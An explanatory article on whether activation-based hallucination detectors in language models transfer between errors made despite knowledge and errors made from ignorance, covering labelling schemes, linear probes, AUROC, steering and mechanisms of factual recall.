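# Do hallucination detectors transfer between errors made despite knowledge and errors made from ignorance?

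## Two kinds of factual error, and how a probe reads a model's activations

A hallucination is a factually wrong answer that a large language model gives as if it were true. Some hallucinations occur because the model never learned the fact, while others occur even though the model answers correctly when asked in another way. One type of detector is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Researchers usually train these classifiers on errors without sorting them by cause.

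Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) describe two cases in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, who became the first chancellor of a united Germany in 1990. After a neutral prompt, the model correctly answered Helmut Kohl. After a prompt that began with three other questions and false answers to them, it answered John F. Kennedy. The false answers came from a list that, for example, gives Berlin as the capital of France. They also asked Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, who was the longest-serving captain in the history of Manchester United. The correct answer is Bryan Robson, but Gemma answered Roy Keane after both kinds of prompt.

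The Kennedy answer is a knowledge-present error, which Simhi and colleagues label HK+, because the model answers the same question correctly and consistently under a neutral prompt. The Keane answer is a knowledge-absent error, or HK-, because the model never produces the correct answer, however often the researchers sample it. "Knowledge" here is defined by the model's behaviour, and the rules for measuring it need care.

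Knowledge-present errors also occur when the prompt contains no false statements. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), reports that Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal after an ordinary prompt. It named the Arctic fox after a prompt that asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses and included only one example, which was correct.

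The two kinds of error need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer, whereas a model that holds the fact may only need a better prompt or an adjustment to its internal computation. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) find that the term "hallucination" is still used inconsistently, and propose dividing hallucinations by whether any prompt with the same meaning as the original recovers the correct response.

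This distinction raises the question of whether detectors transfer, meaning whether they can detect a kind of error that was absent from their training data. For example, would a classifier trained to flag answers like Roy Keane also flag answers like John F. Kennedy, and vice versa? Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering short factual questions, so it may not hold for much larger models or for long answers.

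### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, two older open models, each have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers.

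After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The model's factual knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of weights that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. A fact, such as Kohl being chancellor in 1990, exists as a tendency of the whole computation to produce a certain output from a certain input, rather than as a single entry. Geva and colleagues (2023) described how this works for correct answers, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) builds on their account. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add attributes of the person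 to the vectors at the name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the birthplace, and the model outputs "Honolulu".

### Where a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and predicts a label such as "wrong answer". Every token has its own hidden state at every layer, so whoever builds a probe must choose which tokens and layers to use.

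| Reading position | What the model has processed by then | What a probe there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject ("Obama") | The text up to and including the name | Pick up how strongly the model represents the subject |
| Last token of the question or prompt | The whole question, but no word of the answer | Predict an error before the model makes it |
| Last token of the answer | The question and the answer | Judge the answer that the model gave |

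Cheang and colleagues read activations at the subject and at the end of the prompt. They also trained a probe on attention weights, which determine how much the last token draws on the subject. Simhi and colleagues read activations mostly at the end of the answer, but also at the end of the question to test whether a probe could predict an error before the model answered.

The position at which a probe reads the model's activations limits which data can be used to train it. Many datasets contain two copies of each question, one followed by the correct answer and the other by a made-up false one. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of the question is identical in both copies, and no probe could tell them apart there. Training a probe to predict an error before the model answers therefore requires questions labelled by whether the model's own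 answer is correct.

How well a probe works also depends on which layer it reads. The best layer differs between models and even between test sets for the same model, and a researcher who picks the layer with the highest test score will overstate the probe's performance. *HACK* chooses the 15th layer in advance for its tests across prompt settings. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to outputs, compares all layers on a separate development set and keeps the best.

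### The linear probe

Most of the probes at issue are linear. They compute

score = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights with one entry for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With only three entries instead of thousands, a state h = (2, −1, 1), weights w = (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) and b = 0.1 give 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If positive scores stand for errors, the probe flags this answer. In geometric terms, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along it. A linear probe can succeed only if errors and correct answers differ, at least on the whole, along one such direction.

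Training finds w and b. The researcher runs a set of labelled examples through the language model, saves the hidden state of each at the chosen layer and token, and gives it a label y, which is +1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a correct one. Simhi and colleagues first normalised the states and then fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that in its standard form minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b))

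The sum adds a penalty for each training example that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the gap between the two groups, and the constant C sets the balance between a wide gap and small penalties. The method needs little extra computation because the language model does not change and already computes the hidden states. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, names this as a main attraction of the method.

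Simhi and colleagues drew 1,000 examples per label where they had that many, trained on 70% of them and tested on the remaining 30%. The held-out test is essential because a two-way probe of this kind has about 4,000 weights and only 1,400 training examples, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can almost always separate its training set, even if the labels are random. Only held-out examples can show whether the direction the probe learned predicts labels beyond the training set. It is harder to show that the direction represents falsehood, since test examples from the same source share the training set's accidental regularities.

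### AUROC, accuracy and chance

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer.

Suppose a detector gives three errors the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The errors at 0.9 and 0.6 outrank all three correct answers, and the error at 0.4 outranks all but the one at 0.5. Eight of the nine pairs of an error and a correct answer are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score correct answers higher than errors, which can happen when a probe is used on data unlike its training set.

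Accuracy, the share of examples that the detector classifies correctly, also depends on a threshold. In the same example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three errors and raises one false alarm, so accuracy is five in six. With the same scores, a threshold of 0.45 misses the error scored 0.4 and still raises the false alarm, so accuracy falls to four in six.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested a classifier on a kind of sentence it had not seen in training. At one layer, its accuracy was 64% and its AUROC was 0.76. The classifier had rated too many sentences as true. When they used 30% of the new sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Poor accuracy after a transfer can therefore come from a shifted threshold, while a poor AUROC means that the classifier no longer reliably ranks true sentences above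 false ones.

Accuracy should also be compared with chance. With equal numbers of errors and correct answers, guessing yields 50%. If nine answers in ten are correct, a detector that never flags anything reaches 90%. Simhi and colleagues also set a three-way task, in which a classifier sorts answers into correct answers, knowledge-present errors and knowledge-absent errors. A linear classifier for this task has a separate w and b for each class and picks the class with the highest score. With equal classes, chance is 33%, so 50% accuracy is modestly above chance, whereas in a balanced two-way task it is no better than guessing.

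### What a single label for all errors leaves open

Azaria and Mitchell developed much of the current approach to activation-based detection. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They made most of these by filling a template from a table, then swapping in a value from another row to make the false ones. For example, one sentence gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1 and another gives it as 34. They fed each sentence to OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b and recorded the hidden state at one layer. They then trained a small non-linear network on five topics to classify sentences as true or false, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. When they shuffled the labels at random, the network fit only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it had found some genuine regularity in the activations.

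It is less clear what that regularity was. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) later found that the classifier, which had seen only affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones. This result motivated the more robust lie detector in *Truth is Universal* (2024). A classifier that tracked truth itself should have worked on negated sentences too. Accuracy also varied by topic. For Llama 2, at the layer with the best average accuracy, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjectured that the models' training data contained more about cities. If they were right, the method worked best where the model had the knowledge, but they did not test what either model knew.

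Their discussion of why models state falsehoods includes both errors made despite knowledge and errors made from ignorance. A model that has already written "Pluto is the smallest" may finish the sentence falsely, even if its parameters encode the correct facts about Pluto, because that opening is hard to complete truthfully. A model that starts to give the population of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, may not have learned the figure and has to guess. The label "false" covers both kinds of error, as well as sentences like the one about hydrogen and 34, which a researcher wrote and the model might never have produced.

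Cheang and colleagues explain why the mixture could mislead. A model trained on many texts that mention Obama and Chicago together can use the association to state correctly that he studied in Chicago, but also to state falsely that he was born there. They call the false answer an associated hallucination because it depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Such an error is not necessarily knowledge-present, since the model may or may not be able to name Honolulu as his birthplace. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the output is true. A probe could then learn to detect when the model is not recalling anything, which would catch most guesses about obscure people and towns but classify the false answer about Chicago as correct.

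A good overall score would not reveal this. For a fixed set of correct answers, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. When Simhi and colleagues tested Llama on TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset, with false examples in the prompt, they collected 1,675 knowledge-present and 7,356 knowledge-absent errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on the knowledge-absent errors and 0.5 (chance) on the knowledge-present errors would score 0.87 on this mixture, the same as a detector that scored 0.87 on each kind.

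## How researchers decide whether the model knew the answer

The counts of 1,675 and 7,356 errors depend on a judgement about what Llama knew. Researchers cannot look up a fact in a model's parameters, so they infer knowledge from what the model does. Simhi and colleagues use a labelling procedure called WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge). They sort questions by how consistently the model answers them, then change the prompt to find which questions it gets wrong despite knowing the answer. Cheang and colleagues instead classify errors by how strongly the answer depends on the subject of the question. Because the two schemes measure different things, their labels can disagree.

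### Six answers to each question

Simhi and colleagues ran WACK on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open model from the French company Mistral. They took questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, another standard set of factual questions, and kept those with answers of at most five tokens. Each prompt begins with three other questions and their correct answers, which show the model the expected format. The model then answers the question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The label depends on how many of the six answers contain the correct one:

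- None of the six: the model lacks the knowledge, and the error is HK-.
- All six: the model knows the answer, and the question goes on to the next stage.
- One to five: the researchers set the question aside.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales them so they add up to 1. Three candidate answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would then come up about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

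A model can therefore fail all six times and still assign the correct answer some probability. Suppose the correct answer is the one with a probability of 10%. The greedy answer is wrong, and all five samples miss the correct answer about 90% of the time, so WACK would usually label the error HK-. A model whose samples are correct 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting all five right. "Known" thus means that the correct answer is clearly the model's most likely answer under this prompt, and "not known" means that it is much less likely than the top answer.

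Few questions fall between these extremes. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues report that the three models answered 65% to 67% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times and never answered 29% to 32% correctly. On Natural Questions, which is harder, the figures were 31% to 35% and 60% to 64%. Only 3.4% to 5.3% of questions had mixed results. Leaving out the mixed questions makes the labels cleaner, but detectors are then never trained or tested on facts the model only partly knows.

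The settings of six answers, a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of five tokens are somewhat arbitrary. To find out how much they matter, Simhi and colleagues labelled 1,000 TriviaQA questions under eight configurations. They varied the examples in the prompt, the temperature (up to 1.5), the number of samples (up to 10) and the answer length (up to 20 tokens), one at a time. On average, two configurations gave the same label to 93.6% of the questions for Llama, 92.7% for Mistral and 92.2% for Gemma. Two unrelated labellings with the same share of known and unknown questions would agree on only about half. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one configuration had no examples in the prompt, so the prompt's format affects what a model appears to know.

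Agreement shows that the labels are stable, but they could all be wrong in the same way, because all eight configurations check for an exact match with the reference answer and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Simhi and colleagues read 40 answers labelled as hallucinations and found one that was essentially correct. The problem is larger for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, because these models sometimes gave a synonym or did not answer at all. For a later experiment that included them, Simhi and colleagues added stricter filters, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations.

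### Four prompts that turn known answers into errors

In the next stage, the model answers each known question again under a different prompt, with greedy decoding. A wrong answer at this stage counts as HK+. Simhi and colleagues wrote four kinds of prompt, ranging from harmless to openly misleading.

| Prompt | What comes before the question | Known TriviaQA questions answered wrongly | Known Natural Questions answered wrongly |
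|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate, in one of ten wordings, and one example | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother, and one example | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | A story with spelling mistakes about a weak student who only needs to pass a hard test, and one example | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
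| Snowballing | Three questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The ranges cover the three models. False answers in the prompt produce the most errors because a model continues the pattern in its prompt. After such a prompt, Mistral gave red as the colour of the stars on the US flag, although it had answered white every time before. Even the Truthful prompts cause errors on about one in 20 of the TriviaQA questions the models know the answer to.

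For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues replaced the Snowballing prompts with ones closer to ordinary use, such as a polite request for help with a tricky question. On average, error rates were slightly lower than with the Truthful prompts, at 3.7% to 5.2% on TriviaQA and 7.1% to 10.6% on Natural Questions. Four annotators rated how much the everyday prompts seemed to steer the answer, from 1 (very neutral) to 5. The average was 2.6, compared with 3.6 for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

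An HK+ label (an error made despite knowledge) applies to an answer under a particular prompt, because different prompts make the same model fail on different questions. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompts by dividing the number of questions answered wrongly under both by the number answered wrongly under at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 within one model, so more than half of the errors in each pair occurred under only one prompt.

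### Checking the labels by steering

WACK doesn't measure knowledge directly, so its labels need an outside check. As a first check, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually even if the text contained problems. Depending on the model, dataset and prompt, this corrected 9% to 51% of HK+ errors but only 1% to 3% of HK- errors. However, the instruction is almost the same as the sentence from which they had derived the Truthful prompts, which also cause errors. Some of the corrections may therefore come from changing the prompt at all, rather than from asking for accuracy.

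The check in *HACK* leaves the prompt alone and alters the model's activations instead, a technique known as steering. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of the answer over a set of wrong answers, which gives a vector H, and over a set of correct answers, which gives a vector F. While the model processed a new question, they changed its activations E to

E′ = E + α(F − H)

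with α = 5. The change moves the activations away from the average wrong answer and towards the average correct one. They applied it to 48 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention operation in each layer, and chose the heads whose activations best separated wrong answers from correct ones. They computed one set of vectors for HK+ errors and another for HK- errors.

The reasoning is that steering supplies no new facts, so a correct answer after steering must have come from the model's parameters. Steering should therefore help with HK+ errors and do little for HK- errors. In their summary, Simhi and colleagues report that steering corrected up to 22% of HK+ errors and under 8% of HK- errors. In their detailed results, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK- errors on TriviaQA, and 7% to 23% of HK+ errors and 2% to 7% of HK- errors on Natural Questions.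 Steering made at most 7% of previously correct answers wrong.

HK+ errors were easier to correct by steering for every model and every prompt, which supports the idea that the labels track a real difference between groups of errors. The check is much less informative about any single error. Steering failed to correct more than three quarters of the HK+ errors, even though the model had answered all of those questions correctly six times. Steering's failure to correct an error is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't know the answer.

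The way the questions are selected also explains part of the gap. HK+ questions are those where the model ranked the correct answer first under another prompt, so a small amount of steering may be enough to restore it. On an HK- question, steering has to raise the correct answer above at least one wrong answer that ranked higher from the start. Steering would therefore be easier on HK+ questions even if the model had stored the answers to both kinds and merely had weaker access to one kind.

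The main weakness of behavioural labels is that a model may encode a fact that it fails to produce. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Gekhman and colleagues (2025), who found that models can encode specific facts yet consistently fail to generate them. Some errors labelled HK-, meaning made from ignorance, may therefore be errors made despite knowledge. Kim and colleagues propose counting an answer as known if any prompt with the same meaning recovers it. Their rule would move some HK- errors to the other category, because WACK uses only one neutral prompt to test whether the model knows a fact.

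### Blocking the subject of the question

Cheang and colleagues labeled errors by intervening in the model's computation. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete it with greedy decoding. They called correct completions factual associations, and tested how much each wrong completion depended on the subject.

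In the test, the model processes the same sentence again with attention from the subject tokens blocked, so the rest of the sentence receives no information about the subject. If the model's prediction hardly changes, the subject contributed little to it, but if it changes a lot, the wrong answer relied on something the model had associated with the subject.

Cheang and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If P is the distribution over possible next tokens before blocking, Q is the distribution after blocking, and M is the average of the two, then

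JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all tokens. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose that a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% and all other tokens together 20%, and that blocking "Obama" reverses these figures. Treating the other tokens as a single option, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking the subject only lowers the probability of a guess from 40% to 30%, the divergence is about 0.008.

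They set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. A wrong answer is an associated hallucination (AH) if its divergence is above the threshold, and an unassociated hallucination (UH) otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 AHs and 7,381 UHs, while Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. AHs made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors and about 14% of Mistral's.

These shares depend on the threshold. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers also fall below it, perhaps around half. A wrong answer can therefore depend on the subject about as much as many correct answers do and still count as a UH. A lower threshold would turn some UHs into AHs, and the definition provides no natural cutoff.

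The procedure's one advantage over WACK is that it needs no special prompt to provoke errors. It classifies the mistakes a model makes when it completes a plain sentence. However, it does not test whether the model knows the right answer.

### Asking for the decisive facts separately

A third approach splits a question into the facts needed to answer it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested commercial and open models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names and a short biography that fits both people, then a fact that rules out one of them. The model has to choose the right person without a web search.

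Hu and colleagues give the example of a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. It may pick Einstein because it associates him so strongly with relativity, even though the word "not" excludes him. To find out whether such an error comes from missing knowledge, they also ask the model, in two separate questions for each pair, whether the decisive fact rules out the wrong candidate and whether it is compatible with the right one.

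Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 699 cases (23.9%) at its low thinking setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering. In 60.66% of these errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. It had answered one correctly in 38% and neither in 1.29%.

The share of errors with both facts correct ranged from 36% to 80% across the eight combinations of model and setting. The same Claude model had the lowest share at its high thinking setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest at its high setting. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were between 45% and 58%. No model got both facts wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors at any setting. Unlike most of the evidence on this topic, these results come from systems far larger than 9 billion parameters.

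Claude at the low setting chose the wrong scientist in 19% of the pairs for which it had answered both separate questions correctly, compared with 40% of the others. Pairs with both answers correct made up 76% of all pairs but only 60.66% of its errors. When Hu and colleagues put full profiles of both candidates into the prompt, the number of errors fell from 699 to 5, which suggests that the comparison is easy once the facts are in the prompt.

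These errors resemble HK+ errors, but Hu and colleagues test whether the model knows the facts from which the answer follows, whereas WACK tests whether it can correctly answer, six times out of six, the same question that it later gets wrong. A model can know both facts and still fail to retrieve or combine them when it has to choose between two people. Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to strong associations learned in training, although they could not observe these associations inside commercial models.

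### Where the labels disagree

Errors driven by association are also what Cheang and colleagues call AHs, so it is tempting to treat HK+ and AH as two names for the same thing. But the false answer that Obama was born in Chicago can be an AH whether or not the model would name Honolulu after another prompt. All four combinations are possible:

| | Associated (AH): depends strongly on the subject | Unassociated (UH): depends weakly on the subject |
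|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present (HK+)** | A model that always names Honolulu after a neutral prompt says, after a misleading one, that Obama was born in Chicago. | The same model, after three false answers, says that Obama was born in Portland, and would say much the same of anyone. |
| **Knowledge absent (HK-)** | A model that never names Honolulu says that Obama was born in Chicago. | A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, a little-known person, guesses that she was born in Portland. |

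The examples are constructed, but errors that Simhi and colleagues collected suggest that the mismatch occurs in practice. Gemma's answer of Roy Keane is HK-, but Keane did captain Manchester United, so the answer almost certainly depends on what the model has learned about the club. Llama never gave the correct number of pipers in "The Twelve Days of Christmas", which is eleven, but answered twelve, a number that appears in the title. A test that blocks attention from the subject would probably classify both errors as AHs, although Simhi and colleagues did not run it.

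Because the two pairs of labels don't match, results about one pair may not apply to the other. Cheang and colleagues report that AHs resemble correct answers inside the model much more than UHs do, and that they are harder to detect. These findings would apply to HK+ errors only if many HK+ errors were also AHs. LLaMA might give the right answer under another prompt for many of its 1,406 AHs or for very few, since knowing that an answer is wrong and depends on the subject isn't enough to tell. To measure the overlap, researchers would have to take one set of errors, sample repeated answers to the questions that produced them, and block attention from the subject in those same errors.

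## What happens inside the model when each kind of error is produced

After sorting the answers, Cheang and colleagues compared correct answers, associated hallucinations (AHs) and unassociated hallucinations (UHs) at each stage of the model's computation. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) had already mapped those stages in two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), but only for questions that the models answered correctly.

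### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 unfinished statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which it correctly predicted the next word (here, "Apple"). They describe recall in three steps.

In the first step, the early layers enrich the subject by adding information about it to the hidden state at its last token. Geva and colleagues examined this hidden state with the logit lens, which applies the operation that normally turns the model's final vector into a ranking of possible next words. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's ranking included "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

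Most of this information comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in each layer. When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2, the share of related words fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead lowered it by less than 30%.

In the second step, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token. In the third, attention at the last token uses the relation to pick out the right attribute of the subject. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. In 68% of GPT-2's statements, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the model's final answer first. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention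 selects it from many candidates rather than just copying it.

Cheang and colleagues describe the second step as attention carrying information about the subject, rather than the relation, to the last token. In both accounts, the subject can influence the answer only through attention.

The roles of MLPs and attention in storing facts may differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen store factual associations more in attention.

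### How strongly the model represents the subject

Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They first measured the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the hidden states at the person's name. They averaged the norm for each type of answer and divided each average by the average for correct answers.

In LLaMA, the ratio for AHs was close to 1 in all layers. For UHs it was below 1 in nearly all layers and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15. The model represents the subject about as strongly before an AH as before a correct answer, and somewhat more weakly before a UH. But a 5% gap between averages is small, and many individual UHs may have norms as large as those of correct answers.

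To explain the gap, Cheang and colleagues looked at the matrix of weights that produces each MLP's output. Such a matrix amplifies vectors in some directions much more than in others. They took the directions that it amplifies most and calculated how much of the input x lies in them:

r(x) = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖²

where P removes every part of x that lies outside those directions. If x = (3, 4) and the matrix mainly amplifies the first entry, then Px = (3, 0) and r(x) = 9/25, or 0.36. An input with a low r(x) produces a weaker output, which adds less to the subject's hidden state.

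In both models, r(x) was clearly lower for UHs than for AHs. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to represent the subjects of AHs and correct answers well during training, but not those of UHs. They compared r(x) at the layer where the norms of UHs differed most from those of correct answers, so this explanation of the gap may be weaker at other layers.

If training is the cause, UHs should mostly concern people who rarely appear in the training data. Cheang and colleagues used monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of this and sorted the subjects into three groups. For LLaMA, the least and most popular groups had these shares:

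| Subjects | Correct answers | AHs | UHs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

AHs therefore made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular. Someone who mostly asks about famous people would see AHs much more often than you would expect from their overall share of 16%. Popularity is also a poor way to tell AHs from correct answers, because both become more common as it rises.

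### What reaches the last token

The next measurement is how much the subject contributes to the hidden state at the last token, where the model produces its answer. In each layer, Cheang and colleagues add up what all the attention heads carry over from the subject:

a = Σₖ Σⱼ Aⱼₖ (hₖVⱼ)Oⱼ

Here hₖ is the hidden state of the k-th subject token in the previous layer, and Aⱼₖ is the weight that head j at the last token gives to it. The head's matrices Vⱼ and Oⱼ determine which information it takes from hₖ and how it writes that information to the last token. The sum a is a vector whose norm shows how much the subject contributes.

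In LLaMA's middle layers, this norm was large for both correct answers and AHs, and consistently smaller for UHs. Cheang and colleagues find the flow of information just as strong when the model gives an AH as when it answers correctly, although Yüksekgönül and colleagues (2024) had proposed that strong attention to the subject is a sign of a correct answer.

The subject's contribution also affects how much the hidden states at the last token differ from prompt to prompt. Cheang and colleagues compared pairs of hidden states u and v of the same answer type by their cosine similarity:

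cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In LLaMA's early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 for correct answers, AHs and UHs. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and AHs, but only to about 0.5 for UHs.

The similarity starts high because all the prompts end in "is", as in "The name of the father of [subject] is", so the vector at the last token starts out the same. These vectors can diverge only through the information that attention brings in from earlier tokens. If little information arrives from the subject, they still mainly reflect the wording that the prompts share, and the hidden states stay close together.

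A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a part t, which all prompts share, and a part s, which is specific to the subject, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. If every s has the same length, the similarity of two states is

‖t‖² / (‖t‖² + ‖s‖²)

A similarity of 0.5 means that the subject-specific part, s, is as long as the shared part, t, while a similarity of 0.2 means that s is twice as long as t. On this account, s is half as long relative to t for UHs as it is for correct answers and AHs. The difference in similarity may have other causes too. Similarity would be higher for UHs if more of their prompts asked for the same relation, or if the model kept guessing the same few common names.

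Finally, Cheang and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the next token. They measured how spread out these were by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model gives one name a probability of 80% and two others 10% each, the entropy is about 0.9 bits. If it gives ten names 10% each, the entropy is 3.3 bits. Entropy was low for correct answers and AHs and much higher for UHs. When the model has little information about a person, it spreads the probability across many plausible names for the father. A strong association concentrates the probability on a few names connected with the person, whether or not one of them is right.

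### Which differences follow from the labels

Cheang and colleagues labelled errors by blocking attention from the subject, so the difference in the subject's contribution to the last token is expected, as they acknowledge. The similarity between AHs and correct answers is also expected, because the threshold they used means that every AH depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does.

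Cheang and colleagues also disrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, one layer at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. The same layers and tokens mattered for correct answers and AHs, while the effects were much weaker for UHs. They treat this as independent evidence that AHs and correct answers share a mechanism. But the result at the subject is only partly independent, because a disruption there has to pass through attention to affect the answer, and UHs are by definition the errors for which attention to the subject matters little.

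The way errors are labeled may also explain part of the difference in entropy. If a model spreads its probability over many common names, removing the subject may change the distribution little, and the error then counts as a UH. The similarity of hidden states at the last token has the same weakness, since it depends on how much information from the subject reaches that token.

The norms at the subject and the overlap with the MLP weights are better evidence because the labelling procedure does not measure either of them. Both describe the subject's hidden state before attention passes it on. Popularity is even more independent of the labelling because it comes from Wikipedia, not the model. On all three measures, AHs are close to correct answers and UHs are further away.

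### Weak subject knowledge and failed extraction

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues had already traced errors to different steps of recall. They tested Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J on about 80,000 factual prompts. For each error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject and checked how high the correct answer ranked. If it did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, because the model had not retrieved enough knowledge about the subject. If it did, they called the error an extraction hallucination, because the model had retrieved the answer but failed to select it.

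| Model | Questions answered correctly | Enrichment errors (share of all errors) | Extraction errors (share of all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

To test whether these steps cause the errors, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject until the model preferred the correct answer. They then swapped the outputs of individual components between the correct and incorrect runs. Enrichment errors depended mostly on MLPs in the lower layers, while extraction errors depended mostly on attention in the upper layers, just before the answer.

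Extraction errors resemble knowledge-present errors in that the correct answer seems to be available inside the model. They were also easier to correct than enrichment errors. Noise made the model favor the right answer in 55% of trials for extraction errors and 14% for enrichment errors. This fits Simhi and colleagues' finding that steering corrects more HK+ (knowledge-present) errors than HK- (ignorance) errors.

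Extraction errors also resemble AHs. Their subjects were strongly associated with the true answer and even more strongly with the wrong one, as measured by the similarity of the words' input vectors. Both associations were weaker for enrichment errors.

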